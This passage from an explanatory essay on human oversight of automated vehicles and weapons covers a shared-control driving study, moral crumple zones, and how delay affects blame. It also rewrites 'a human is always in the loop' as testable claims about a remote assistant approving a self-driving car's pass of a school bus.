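3. People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Each action of the automation can be linked to a person who knows that they are responsible.

The 24 participants drove on a simulated country road, overtaking slower traffic. The car held a steady 50 km/h, and they had only a steering wheel. After one manual run, each person did four runs in each of two modes. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation pushed on the wheel at the same time. In traded control, a light push gave the person full authority, and the automation gradually took over again after the person had stopped pushing for a second.

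In every assisted run, the automation followed a recorded path towards a motorcycle, a kind of error the researchers had warned people it could make. After each run, people rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether they and the car understood each other and worked towards the same goal, and whether they felt responsible. These questions covered the last three properties, and the first property was the same in both modes.

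With shared control, people reacted to the planted error faster, kept a longer time to collision, and needed less force on the wheel. But part of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. Under shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the person's push opposed the automation's, so they might have counted someone who was only holding the wheel steady.

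The study mainly aimed to find out whether a computer could infer people's sense of control from their driving. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more people and the automation pushed against each other, the less people felt that the car understood them. That result is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 15 tests. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who reacted later to the planted error felt more in control, but this result is weaker and could more easily be a coincidence.

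The one confirmed link shows why such ratings can't establish tracking. The automation followed the same recorded path whatever the driver wanted, and people felt understood when that path happened to suit them. George and colleagues accept this, and suggest that designers could create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the steering forces, without making the car any more responsive to the driver. That could make driving more pleasant, but it could also make drivers think the car is responding to their reasons when it isn't.

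Some people wrote that they felt more responsible when they distrusted the automation or had to supervise it. One felt less responsible knowing that the car could finish a manoeuvre without them.

George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for the method, not as general findings, because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. The simulator had no link delay. With a half-second loop delay, the car would travel about 7 metres before a push on the wheel took effect, and people would feel the automation's response late. A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with added delay and see whether people's ratings fall along with their actual chance of avoiding the motorcycle.

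### Blame without influence

People sometimes get the blame for events they could hardly have changed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organizations behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, Elish argues, attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automated systems and controls they had to work with.

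Delay can make a remote driver look more at fault than they are. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car, and the car's recording shows the pedestrian in the road for 1.65 seconds before the brakes engage. If the video took 0.3 seconds to reach the driver, the command 0.08 seconds to return, and the brakes 0.27 seconds to respond, the driver reacted in one second. An investigator without synchronized records from the car and the driver's station would also blame the driver for the 0.65 seconds of equipment delay.

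If the car was going 10 metres per second and the pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, the veto window was half a second. Even an instant reaction would have been too late. Blaming the driver for failing to stop would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone.

The Austin school bus case is less clear, because the remote agent's wrong answer apparently let the car proceed. But the software selected the question, and the company designed the agent's working conditions. It would be fair to hold the agent responsible for the wrong answer, but not for the decision to let the car proceed on a single answer.

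### Responsibility without moment-to-moment control

Some people would reply that this focus on influence at the last second is too narrow. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drive drunk. Likewise, a company that sends a car into city traffic at 36 km/h over a slow link can be responsible for a collision that nobody could prevent once the pedestrian stepped out.

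The reply is convincing for organizations that know the risks. If a fleet makes 400,000 trips a week and each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a certain type of crash, the company can expect about 21 such crashes a year. It can't predict where they will happen, but it can reduce their number by lowering the speed, improving the link or withdrawing the cars. US military policy is similar, since Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate care from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon.

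The reply works less well for an individual operator. A person is responsible for relying on a system only if they know roughly how it can fail and have a real chance to refuse to use it. A remote driver who doesn't know the total delay, and who would lose their job by turning down a trip, has much less of that knowledge and freedom. Their employer could have measured the delay and changed the route.

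Even where the reply succeeds, it can show that a person is responsible for what the machine did, but not that a person could have changed it at the time. The draft Senate bill risks confusing responsibility with control by requiring "ultimate human responsibility". A commander can accept responsibility for every strike by a drone that nobody can stop. A company or army should therefore claim responsibility and control separately, with separate evidence for each.

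### Rewriting "a human is always in the loop"

The sentence "a human is always in the loop" doesn't specify which act requires a person, so nobody can test it. The table contains a version rewritten for a self-driving car that stops for a bus and requests a remote assistant's permission to pass. The numbers are invented, but a company could replace them with its own.

| Part of the claim | Testable version | What would disprove it |
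|---|---|---|
| Decision | The car doesn't pass a stopped bus until a remote assistant approves that particular pass. | The car passes a bus without approval. |
| Delay range | The claim holds for round-trip delays of up to 0.6 seconds, including camera and brakes. If the delay is longer, the car rejects the approval. | The car accepts an approval with a delay of 0.7 seconds. |
| Person's evidence | The assistant sees the bus, its signals and both sides of the road, and the age of the picture. They don't see the software's guess before they answer. | A view is missing, or the guess appears early. |
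| Link loss | The car stays where it is if the link fails before approval. If the link fails during the pass, the car stops unless it is already too late to stop before the place where children cross. | The car starts, or keeps going when it could have stopped. |
| Measured influence | Reversing the assistant's answer in a replay changes whether the car passes in at least 98% of cases. When the software's guess is wrong, assistants answer correctly at least 90% of the time. | Either figure is lower in a large enough test. |
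| Veto window | The assistant watches the whole pass. After the car starts, a correction can prevent harm for 3.8 seconds, of which delay uses up at most 0.6. | The assistant turns to another car, or less time remains. |

The first influence figure shows whether the car acts on the assistant's answers, and the second shows whether those answers add anything to the software's existing prediction. An assistant who approved every request would do well on the first and badly on the second.

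Some of these figures need a lot of data. If assistants answered correctly in 90 out of 100 cases where the software was wrong, their true success rate could be from about 82% to 95%, which wouldn't establish the claimed 90%. They would need about 96 correct answers. The word "always" is harder to support. If a company records 1,000 stopped buses and no unapproved passes, the true rate of unapproved passes could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that met 50 stopped buses a day would make an unapproved pass about once a week.

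The rewritten claim covers only the decision to pass a bus. If a child runs into the road in front of the same car, the car's software probably has to brake before any remote person can respond, so the company would have to say that no person controls that decision. The company could still explain who set the braking rules and how they tested them.

A testable claim can also include a final period in which the person has no veto. For a drone, the claim might be that an operator selects one truck from a picture less than a second old, and that the drone attacks only that truck and breaks off if it loses sight of the truck for two seconds. If the link fails, the drone continues for at most ten seconds, during which nobody can stop it. On a street where something relevant changes every two minutes on average, there is about an 8% chance that the approval will go out of date in those ten seconds.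 A commander can decide whether that is acceptable, but couldn't if told only that a human is in the loop.

Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a system is safe, because a person who controls a decision can still make it badly. The results also apply only to the software, link and staffing that the company tested. Waymo's August 2025 software release changed how its cars behaved around school buses, so a company would need to repeat at least some of the tests after every such update.
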